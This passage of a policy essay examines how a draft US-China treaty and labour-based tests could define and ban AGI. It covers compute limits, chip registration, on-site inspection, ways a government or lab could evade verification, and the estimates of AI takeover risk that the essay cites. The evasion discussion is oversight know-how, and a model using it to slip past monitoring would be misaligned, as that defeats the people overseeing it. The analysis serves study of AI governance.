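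For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty would also limit further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall downloaded copies, but they can stop companies from making large improvements to them.

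### Counting the chips

Enforcing a limit on computing power depends on an accurate count of chips, which the treaty measures against the H100, an AI chip from Nvidia. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, without telling inspectors. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every larger cluster and put it in a declared facility. It would also have to update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are, but small clusters might have to move into bigger buildings, where their owners would use them remotely.

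The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring starts, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the prohibited level.

New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

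Inspectors would then check whether the registered chips are being used for training or for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. They could watch the site through tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't rule out prohibited training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Lantern could keep selling its existing chatbot under these rules.

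### Harmless large models and dangerous small ones

An input-based rule is attractive because two governments can agree on a FLOP count even if they disagree about what intelligence is. But the count measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. A company that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on weather records would break the rule, although nobody expects such a model to escape its owners' control.

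The treaty allows exemptions for such cases, and mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The head of its technical body would grant them, and the United States or China could veto any of them. Easy cases can therefore be decided by the numerical limit alone, but officials with wide discretion would decide many of the cases that matter most to industry. Either country might veto an exemption more for trade reasons than for safety.

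The limit is also deliberately low. Dozens of models have passed 10²⁴ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so most of what the rule would stop in its first year would probably be harmless. Scher and colleagues answer that training methods will improve before any treaty takes effect, and that setting the limit too high could be an irreversible mistake. Whether the added safety justifies blocking harmless work depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The rule would give up a great deal for very little if Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01 per cent for an AI takeover is right, but the loss would seem negligible to anyone who shares Tegmark's much higher estimate.

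The drafters worry more that the treaty will miss dangerous AI than that it will restrict harmless AI. A modest training run on the right biological data might produce a model that helps people make weapons. A limit on training also doesn't count the extra computing that models such as OpenAI's o3 do while they answer. The treaty also depends on existing models being unable to do much AI research by themselves. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025. By June 2026 Scher, the lead author, expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask finished models to do, which the drafters consider much more invasive.

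### How a fixed limit loses force

Even a limit that was exactly right on the day of signing would become too high as training methods improved. If training methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would have taken 10²⁴ × *gᵗ* FLOP at the start. To hold the permitted level of ability constant, governments would have to divide the limit by *gᵗ*.

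| Years after signing | Worth of a capped run, 3 times a year | Limit needed, 3 times a year | Worth of a capped run, 6 times a year | Limit needed, 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

After three years, a capped run is equivalent to one 27 times larger at the slower rate and 216 times larger at the faster one. At the slower rate, it would match a run at Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP after a little over six years.

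Scher and colleagues take their threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen months. Halving every five months would mean slightly more than a fivefold improvement a year, so a sixfold rate is just outside that range. The sixfold rate is still worth considering because progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2.

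These rates may overstate the problem for training runs within the treaty's limit. Some of the most important improvements have different effects at large and small scale, so a gain measured on a very large model may not carry over to one within the limit. But even the slower rate would undermine the treaty's other thresholds. A set of 16 unregistered chips needs two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of threefold annual gains, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. With sixfold annual gains, holding capability constant over those three years would require lowering the limit below 10²² FLOP, the threshold under which developers don't have to report anything.

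The treaty lets its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Repeated cuts would bring inspections closer to covering ordinary people's computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from their book *If Anyone Builds It*, that a ban need not be very invasive today because leading models require so many specialised chips. They think meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if research into chips and training methods continues.

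### Restricting research

This is why the treaty restricts research as well as computing, though its drafters call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Article VIII covers research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of training them outside monitored facilities, and better design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Member countries could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

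That phrase brings back the problem of definition. Inspectors would have to recognise progress towards AGI in a research proposal, rather than AGI itself in a finished machine, which is close to what Goertzel and Pitt thought impossible in 2012. An engineer who finds a way for a medical program to learn from fewer examples may have found a way for every program to do so. A standing committee that answers researchers' questions in advance can handle such cases better than a jury can afterwards, but it would still be applying a vague standard, and scientists would be wise to avoid research that comes close to what is banned.

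American courts might also object. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but later dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

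Nobody knows how much the restriction would slow research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making the work illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If effort fell to 10 per cent and the yearly rate of improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell in proportion, methods would improve by about 12 per cent a year instead of threefold. After three years, a capped training run would be worth 1.4 times as much instead of 27 times. The real relationship is unlikely to be this simple, because a few talented people might make most of the discoveries. Still, how long the treaty would remain effective seems to depend far more on the research ban than on the exact training limit.

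### What inspectors could detect

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. It concludes that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments want it enough to let foreign inspectors in. Most of the technical methods still need years of development. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but chips would need better protection against tampering before they could reliably report their own location.

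Very large data centres are hard to hide because of their size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000 H100s, but that smaller clusters are much harder to find. It is also difficult to prove that a known data centre isn't training a large model. Inspectors could repeat a sample of its work, but only on a computer that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. Training requires these groups to exchange far more data than inference does, so a data centre with slow connections could serve a chatbot's users but could not efficiently join a large training run.

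Forbidden research leaves fewer traces. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, each took fewer than eight H100s to develop. He considers experiments on that scale effectively undetectable, and they would fit within the treaty's allowance of 16 unregistered chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so they also need larger tests, which are easier to notice. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to catch someone using a discovery than making one. Scher suggests that they check the code of training runs on registered chips for new methods.

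Scher thinks the hardest problem is a secret data centre run by a government. Of the 28 methods he lists, he thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective against it. A secret project needs skilled people, some of whom may be frightened of what they are building. He suggests modelling rewards for whistleblowers on the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But whistleblowing would become less effective as AI takes over the research, because a government with enough hidden chips would need fewer people who might talk. Scher is uncertain whether countries could verify a research ban, and warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression.

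As written, the treaty would also let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection at short notice and the host country has no right to refuse, though no member has ever demanded one. The draft treaty borrows the idea but requires the consensus of an executive council, whose only members at first would be those two countries. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its spies to monitor the sites that worried it most.

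### The rival that goes on

Opponents of a ban say that a rival state would carry on. Scher and colleagues agree that this would happen if only one country had a ban. They also think a pact between the United States and China alone would fail, probably within a couple of years, as the next developer caught up. They therefore propose putting countries that stay outside the treaty at a disadvantage. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members could buy neither the chips nor the machines that make them. Most countries couldn't build their own because the supply chain is so narrow.

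Members would impose sanctions and visa bans on a government that persisted. As a last resort, Article XII would let them sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The drafters cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise relies on strict enforcement against reckless governments.

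The treaty lets each country set the penalties for individual researchers, requiring only that they be proportionate and severe enough to deter. The paper mentions the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act, and a footnote raises the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Threats of force might work against a small country without nuclear weapons, but they are much less believable against China or the United States. Either could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. It would then be supposed to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters, but it is hard to see who would force it to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced milder versions of this problem. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left and tested one despite sanctions. That record still counts as a success,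 since far more countries could have built nuclear weapons. By the drafters' own reasoning, a similar record would be a failure here, because even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many.

Their deeper answer is that nobody can win the race. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a government gains nothing by building it first, and a rival that understood this would want to stop too. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the treaty's lead author added that letting American companies race ahead of China would give them only a couple of months to make AI safe. These are good arguments for a government that already believes in the danger, but one that thinks it can control superintelligence would be tempted to cheat, most of all when everyone else was obeying. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was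 worried enough to agree to a halt.

Chinese politics may also pose problems. The essay *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that a different treaty, proposed by the campaign group ControlAI, would struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The treaty doesn't specify how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. An appendix describes one possible sequence of stages, which the drafters call hypothetical. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Next they would set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of major training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth they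 would put the full agreement into force. The last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then, eventually, building superintelligence.

By late November 2026 the United States and China had taken a few early steps. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not show that the talks are specifically about superintelligence. China called the same talks an "AI Dialogue", according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

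On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), updated on 21 November, notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

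None of these announcements limits training or research. American chip policy was moving away from the draft treaty, which presumes that members may sell AI chips to one another. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips", and that he could accept selling it none. The Straits Times reported that he and Xi would probably meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

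## 2018 to 2026: defining AGI as a machine that replaces human labour

The draft treaty counts chips because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do. A labour-based rule instead measures ability by the work that people already pay for. Legislators may like this because they know roughly what a bookkeeper does but can't easily say what general intelligence is. The best-known wording is still OpenAI's charter definition, "systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is a reasonable description of a company's goal, but it leaves out several things a prosecutor would need to use it in court.

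"Most" could refer to tasks, hours, jobs or wages. Suppose a system can do 60 of the 100 tasks in a small economy, and those tasks earn a fifth of all wages. It does most of the work if the court counts tasks, but only a fifth if the court counts wages. The charter also doesn't specify which economy to measure. In a country where most people farm, a machine that could do all office work might still not meet the definition.

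Whether to include physical work makes an even bigger difference. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay on the economics of AI, counts every task that any person can do, including physical tasks done through a robot. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post on the blog One Useful Thing, uses a much lower standard, which is that an AI be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The post accepts that this leaves out most actual jobs, and concludes that Anthropic's newest model is "almost" AGI in this limited sense. No AI is close to meeting Cunningham's standard. Later that month, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano, but no model got a single item of laundry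 into the washing machine.

The charter also leaves out price. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, at an average processing cost of $164.34 per attempt. With better control software, it succeeded every time, for $12.72. Astra could do the task in both cases, but few employers would have paid either price.

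Finally, the charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a set of specialised programs might qualify together even if each could do only one job.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure how much paid work AI can do by itself. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, most from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. Each project came with a brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional had produced. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

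An AI system gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job they ordered. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. About 46 per cent of the failures were of amateur quality and 36 per cent were incomplete, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since achieved the highest score, 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. One brief asked for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' versions, but its crudely rounded prongs would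 not have satisfied a jeweller.

Part of the increase came from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that models in the original tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, a budget of $150 per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, passed 8.3 per cent of projects under much the same conditions but with a budget of $50. The model therefore seems to matter as well, although nobody has shown how Opus 4.8 would do with the larger budget.

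The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, jobs that require talking to people, and jobs whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Lantern, the invented chatbot company, expected its next model to do mostly customer service and routine programming. The customer service would not count towards the model's score on this test because it requires talking to people.

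### GDPval

OpenAI's own test of paid work, *GDPval* (2025), produced very different results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. From these they chose 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment. An expert takes seven hours on average to complete a task.

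For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the person's, or better, in 47.6 per cent of cases. Experts agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, so a court's answer would often depend on which expert it relied on.

By February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham attribute much of the gap to the kind of work tested. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit current models, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards video, product design and other visual work, which takes people longer. They also argue that even a perfect score on either test would not mean that AI could do whole jobs, because each task comes with clear instructions and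 everything needed to complete it, whereas an office worker often has to find out what the task is. They expect people to spend less time on the work itself and more on planning, delegating and checking it.

Researchers at Epoch AI, where Brand and Burnham published their comparison, later tested models on tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. That score may still be too low for a model to replace an employee. When Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

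### A sample rule with a number in it

A legislature could turn these tests into a prohibition:

> No one may develop or release an AI system that, without human help, completes at least half the projects on the official list to a standard that a reasonable client would accept, for no more than a professional would charge.

This rule answers most of the questions the charter leaves open. It applies to one system at a time, sets the amount of work at half and includes a price. The official list determines which work counts and whether any of it is physical. The table applies the rule to published results but leaves out price, because not all the tests included a price comparison.

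| Official list | System | Result | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | Legal |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 15.8% | Legal |
| GDPval | Claude Opus 4.1, October 2025 | 47.6% | Legal by 2.4 points |
| GDPval | GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 | 74% | Illegal |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | 65% | Illegal only if partial credit counts |

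The same model can be above the ban's threshold on one test and below it on another. GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent on GDPval at its highest setting and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. Including physical work would make the threshold even harder to reach. If 40 per cent of the projects on the official list were physical and a system failed all of them, it would have to pass 83 per cent of the rest before the ban applied.

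Industry analysts disagree about which work belongs on the list. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose work by its share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their test leaves out government and real estate and covers 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, finance and biology. That may be a good way to track leading models, but a minister who wanted to protect office clerks would need a different list.

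It is hard to say when the sample rule would take effect if the Remote Labor Index were the official list. The best score rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in about eight months. If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2028, but if it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached 50 per cent in about November 2026. Two scores are too few to tell which projection is better. Scale Labs also lists no result for any model newer than Fable 5, so one of the later models could already be capable of scoring above 50 per cent.

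Legislators would also have to freeze the list, or at least the weight given to each kind of work. Suppose they weighted projects by current wages, and a system could do work that earned $40 of every $100 paid in wages. If employers adopt the system and wages for that work fall to $10 while the other $60 stays the same, its legal score falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent ($10 of $70) because it has replaced people. One of Mazeika and colleagues' measures avoids this by tracking how far AI lowers the cost of a fixed bundle of projects. But a fixed bundle goes out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance clients were already asking for new combinations of skills.

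### Testing a system before its release

Inspectors could apply the sample rule to a finished model before its developer released it. Running the 240 projects would cost no more than $36,000 at Fable 5's budget, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Judging the results would take longer. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of their 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour. At that rate, judging one model would take about 2,000 hours, or a week's work for 50 experts. Outside evaluators already do some testing before release. The AI Security Institute and METR were among those who examined Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

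An AI judge would be faster, but it is not yet accurate enough for a criminal law. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, when human evaluators had given it 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the AI judge has trouble using professional software, as do the systems it marks.

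Even with careful human marking, some systems would score too close to the limit to classify reliably. If the 240 projects were a random sample of all the relevant work, a system able to do 53 per cent of that work would still score below half about one time in six. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1 per cent, while the current leaderboard gives it 15.8. A revision that small is unimportant in research, but under a limit of 16 per cent it would decide whether the model was legal.

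The part of the rule that forbids development is much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't test a model on a project before the model exists. They could test unfinished versions during training, which would work best if ability grew steadily, and some evidence suggests that it does. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 judgments by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks. They found little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of work, and concluded that AI mostly improves broadly and continuously. All of their tasks were text-based, so the finding may not hold for animation or architecture. Smooth progress would also make a limit of 50 per cent look arbitrary, because a model just below it would be nearly as capable as one just above it.

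### How a developer could stay just below the line

Suppose Lantern's next model could complete 60 per cent of the official projects, with architecture and animation accounting for 12 of those 60 points. If Lantern trained the model to decline both kinds of work, it would score 48 per cent and be legal. Lantern could then sell a separate program for architecture and animation, which would score 12 per cent by itself. A customer who bought both could still complete 60 per cent of the projects, which is the capability the ban was meant to prevent.

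The statute could close this gap by counting all of one company's products together, but Lantern could then leave the second program to a friendly start-up. The statute could instead count any tools that a system is able to use. But it would then credit almost every leading system with other people's software, since the agents in the Remote Labor Index already use separate programs to generate images, speech and video.

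Versions of a model can differ for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model, as the Hindustan Times explains. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If the safeguards blocked work that Mythos would do, the two could score differently. A regulator would probably have to test the model without its safeguards, because a developer could remove them later.

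A developer could also exploit the price condition by configuring a system to use so much computing power that its work cost slightly more than a professional's, then switching to a cheaper setting after inspectors left. Dropping the condition would prevent this, but the ban would then also apply to machines that no employer could afford.

### What economists expect to be left for people

The effect of a labour-replacing machine on wages is less obvious than it sounds. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, the amount of any kind of work done in the economy is

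X = L + Q/α,

where L is the labour people put in, Q is the computing power assigned to that work and α is the computing power needed to match one person. If α is 5 for nursing and a hospital assigns 20 units, it gets the work of four extra nurses. AGI has arrived when α is a finite number for every kind of work. The number may still be so large that employing a person makes more sense.

Restrepo then assumes that total computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy must expand to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it can leave as it is. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while arts and crafts are probably supplementary. If only people did a bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using computing power to do it. The economy therefore eventually automates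 every bottleneck, although people may still work alongside the machines and keep some supplementary work to themselves.

Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because a person who works saves computing power that has other uses. That saving also limits how high wages can go. Let H be the computing power needed to match everyone's labour, and let Q now be the economy's total computing power. Labour's share of national income can't exceed H/(Q + H). This limit is half when Q equals H, 10 per cent when Q is nine times H, and 1 per cent when Q is 99 times H. As Q grows, labour's share tends to zero and nearly all the growth goes to whoever owns the computers, even though wages are, on average, higher than before AGI.

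Other economists give three reasons why people would keep some work even if machines were better at all of it. It makes sense to use machines where their lead is greatest and leave other work to people, just as a lawyer who types faster than her assistant still does better to practise law. Customers may prefer a person, as concert audiences do. And people may think it wrong to leave some decisions, such as sentencing a defendant, to a machine, however good its decisions are. None of these reasons guarantees that the remaining work would pay enough to live on.

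Restrepo disputes how far the first two go. In his model, the machines become so abundant that they do all the essential work, whatever their relative strengths. He also suggests that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI that knew the patient perfectly was available at any hour. Cunningham adds that for 200 years people have been giving up local tailors and musicians for catalogues and recordings. This is a fair point about goods, but weaker evidence that people would give up human judges.

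This disagreement affects the law because it decides what counts as doing the work. Imagine an AI therapist whose patients recover as well as anyone's, although many people still refuse to see it. On Restrepo's view, it can do a therapist's job. But if patients are paying partly for the company of another person, it can't. If such work made up more than half of the official list, a machine that outperformed people at every measurable task might never break the sample rule. The statute would have to specify whether the reasonable client knows who did the work. GDPval hides who did the work from its graders, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that involve contact with clients, which include the hardest cases.

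Both sides expect people to go on working after AGI arrives, so employment figures would be a poor test of whether a company had built it. A shortage of computing power could also limit job losses. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. If an artificial worker needed as much computing power as a brain, those computers could run only 1,000 to 100,000 of them. Cunningham is far more optimistic. He expects roughly 100 million H100-class chips by 2030 and counts each as one worker. On the lower figures, a company could discover how to replace everyone but have the hardware to replace at most 100,000 workers. A ban based on job losses would therefore not apply until enough data centres had been built, whereas one based on ability would apply from the first working copy.

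### Dangerous specialists and many small replacements

A rule that defines AGI by its ability to replace human labour would not cover a system that has one dangerous skill but cannot do most jobs. For example, an AI that could break into power grids but not edit a video or design a logo would complete few of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Changing the official list would reduce this problem. Cybersecurity, biology and AI that improves itself are three of the 11 fields in the test by Kan and colleagues, so a rule based on their list would at least cover the abilities that worry people most. But a system that excelled in those three fields and failed in the other eight would score only about 27 per cent if every field had equal weight. Legislators could set a separate limit for each dangerous field, but this would be a ban on precursor capabilities, which are difficult to measure,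 and would no longer depend on how much labour the system replaced.

The rule also does not cover job losses that no single system causes. Suppose ten companies each sell a program that can do a different 8 per cent of paid work. Together the programs can do 80 per cent of it, yet each is legal. A statute could instead set a limit for the whole market, but somebody would have to decide which company to punish when the total crossed it. The company whose product pushed the total over the limit might have automated less work than any of the others.

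Companies can use AI to cut jobs without a universal machine. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* reports that American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, citing Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. The true number could be higher or lower, because an employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace workers with AI without saying so. Using payroll records, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) finds only modest differences overall between the jobs most and least exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared. The gap is clear among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the sample. Fable 5, which has the best published score on the Remote Labor Index, would have had to complete more than three times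 as many projects to break the sample rule.

### A limit on generality to protect jobs

One proposal would regulate how general a system is instead of how much work it can do. The Inverted Passion blog post *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI* recommends that governments score new systems on the ten mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI, and forbid the release of any system that scores above a limit. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold would remain legal, and people would supply the generality the tools lacked. Governments would review the measure every quarter because the field changes quickly.

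There is a good economic argument for limiting how general machines can be. A translator whose work goes to a translation program can retrain as a teacher or a salesperson, and the program can't do those jobs. A general machine might learn the new job before the translator did. Limiting generality would leave displaced workers other jobs to move into, even if it didn't save their old ones.

But workers can't always move to other jobs so easily, and a narrow machine can replace many of them at once. A self-driving lorry that can only drive would score close to zero for generality but could still put a large share of lorry drivers out of work. If ten narrow systems arrived within a few years, displaced drivers, translators and bookkeepers would compete for the same remaining jobs. The limit on generality would also block some general systems that threaten few jobs, since a high score on tests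 of memory and reasoning doesn't mean an employer would accept the system's work. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues but completed only 1.7 per cent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

With quarterly reviews, a developer might start a year-long training run under one limit and finish it under another. The proposal would also restrict only deployment, not research. Lantern could build a fully general system, keep it in its own offices, dismiss most of its staff and sell the system's work without ever releasing it.

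## 2023 to 2026: whether the labour framing would make a ban more acceptable

Campaigners for a ban can define AGI differently from the law they want. A statute could limit computing power while its supporters talk about jobs, and voters might back it without knowing the technical details. Defining AGI as a machine that replaces human labour in general could therefore help to pass a ban, even if that definition makes an awkward legal test.

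1. Leading developers say they want a machine that can do most or all of the work people are paid for.
2. Few people want a machine to replace them.
3. Most people can picture losing their job more easily than they can picture human extinction.
4. A ban on a machine that replaces people in general would leave useful tools legal, such as translation programs and software that reads X-rays.
5. Unions, professional bodies, churches and small businesses that would ignore a campaign about extinction might therefore support this one.

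The companies' aims are public, so campaigners can quote OpenAI's charter instead of making predictions. The claim about useful tools is weaker because it depends on how the law defines AGI, and a legal test based on labour is hard to write. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that people who hate the idea of losing their jobs to a machine would favour a ban on research. They may prefer a pension, a shorter week or a rule about their own workplace.

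### Miller's forecast of a backlash

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, made an early version of this argument in May 2023. He wrote that most forecasts of AGI focus on how hard the science is and assume that money and talent will remain available. He thought a moral backlash could cut off both.

Miller listed unemployment first among the likely triggers of a backlash, followed by sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence. He expected office jobs to go before manual ones, so the newly unemployed would include lawyers, accountants, journalists and software engineers. These people are educated and politically active. They would suddenly have free time, some would have savings to live on, and many would be angry on behalf of their children. Miller expected job losses to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years.

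He relied more on shame than on law. If the public came to see AI research as evil, researchers who are used to admiration would move to other well-paid work. Investors would worry about their reputations, and then banks, landlords and caterers would refuse to serve AI companies. Legislation would follow, as he thought it had for chemical weapons and human cloning.

One advantage of a stigma over a statute is that nobody needs a definition of AGI to turn down a job at a company that wants to build it. But people apply stigmas crudely, so a programmer who works on cancer scans might suffer along with one who works for Lantern, the invented chatbot company. A stigma can also fade. Miller himself gives the example of cannabis, which many American states legalised once people stopped disapproving of it.

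Funding had not stopped two years later, when The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* (2025) described trillions of dollars flowing into data centres. But Miller's earliest date for a backlash over jobs is 2028, so it is too soon to say he was wrong.

### Accidents as warnings

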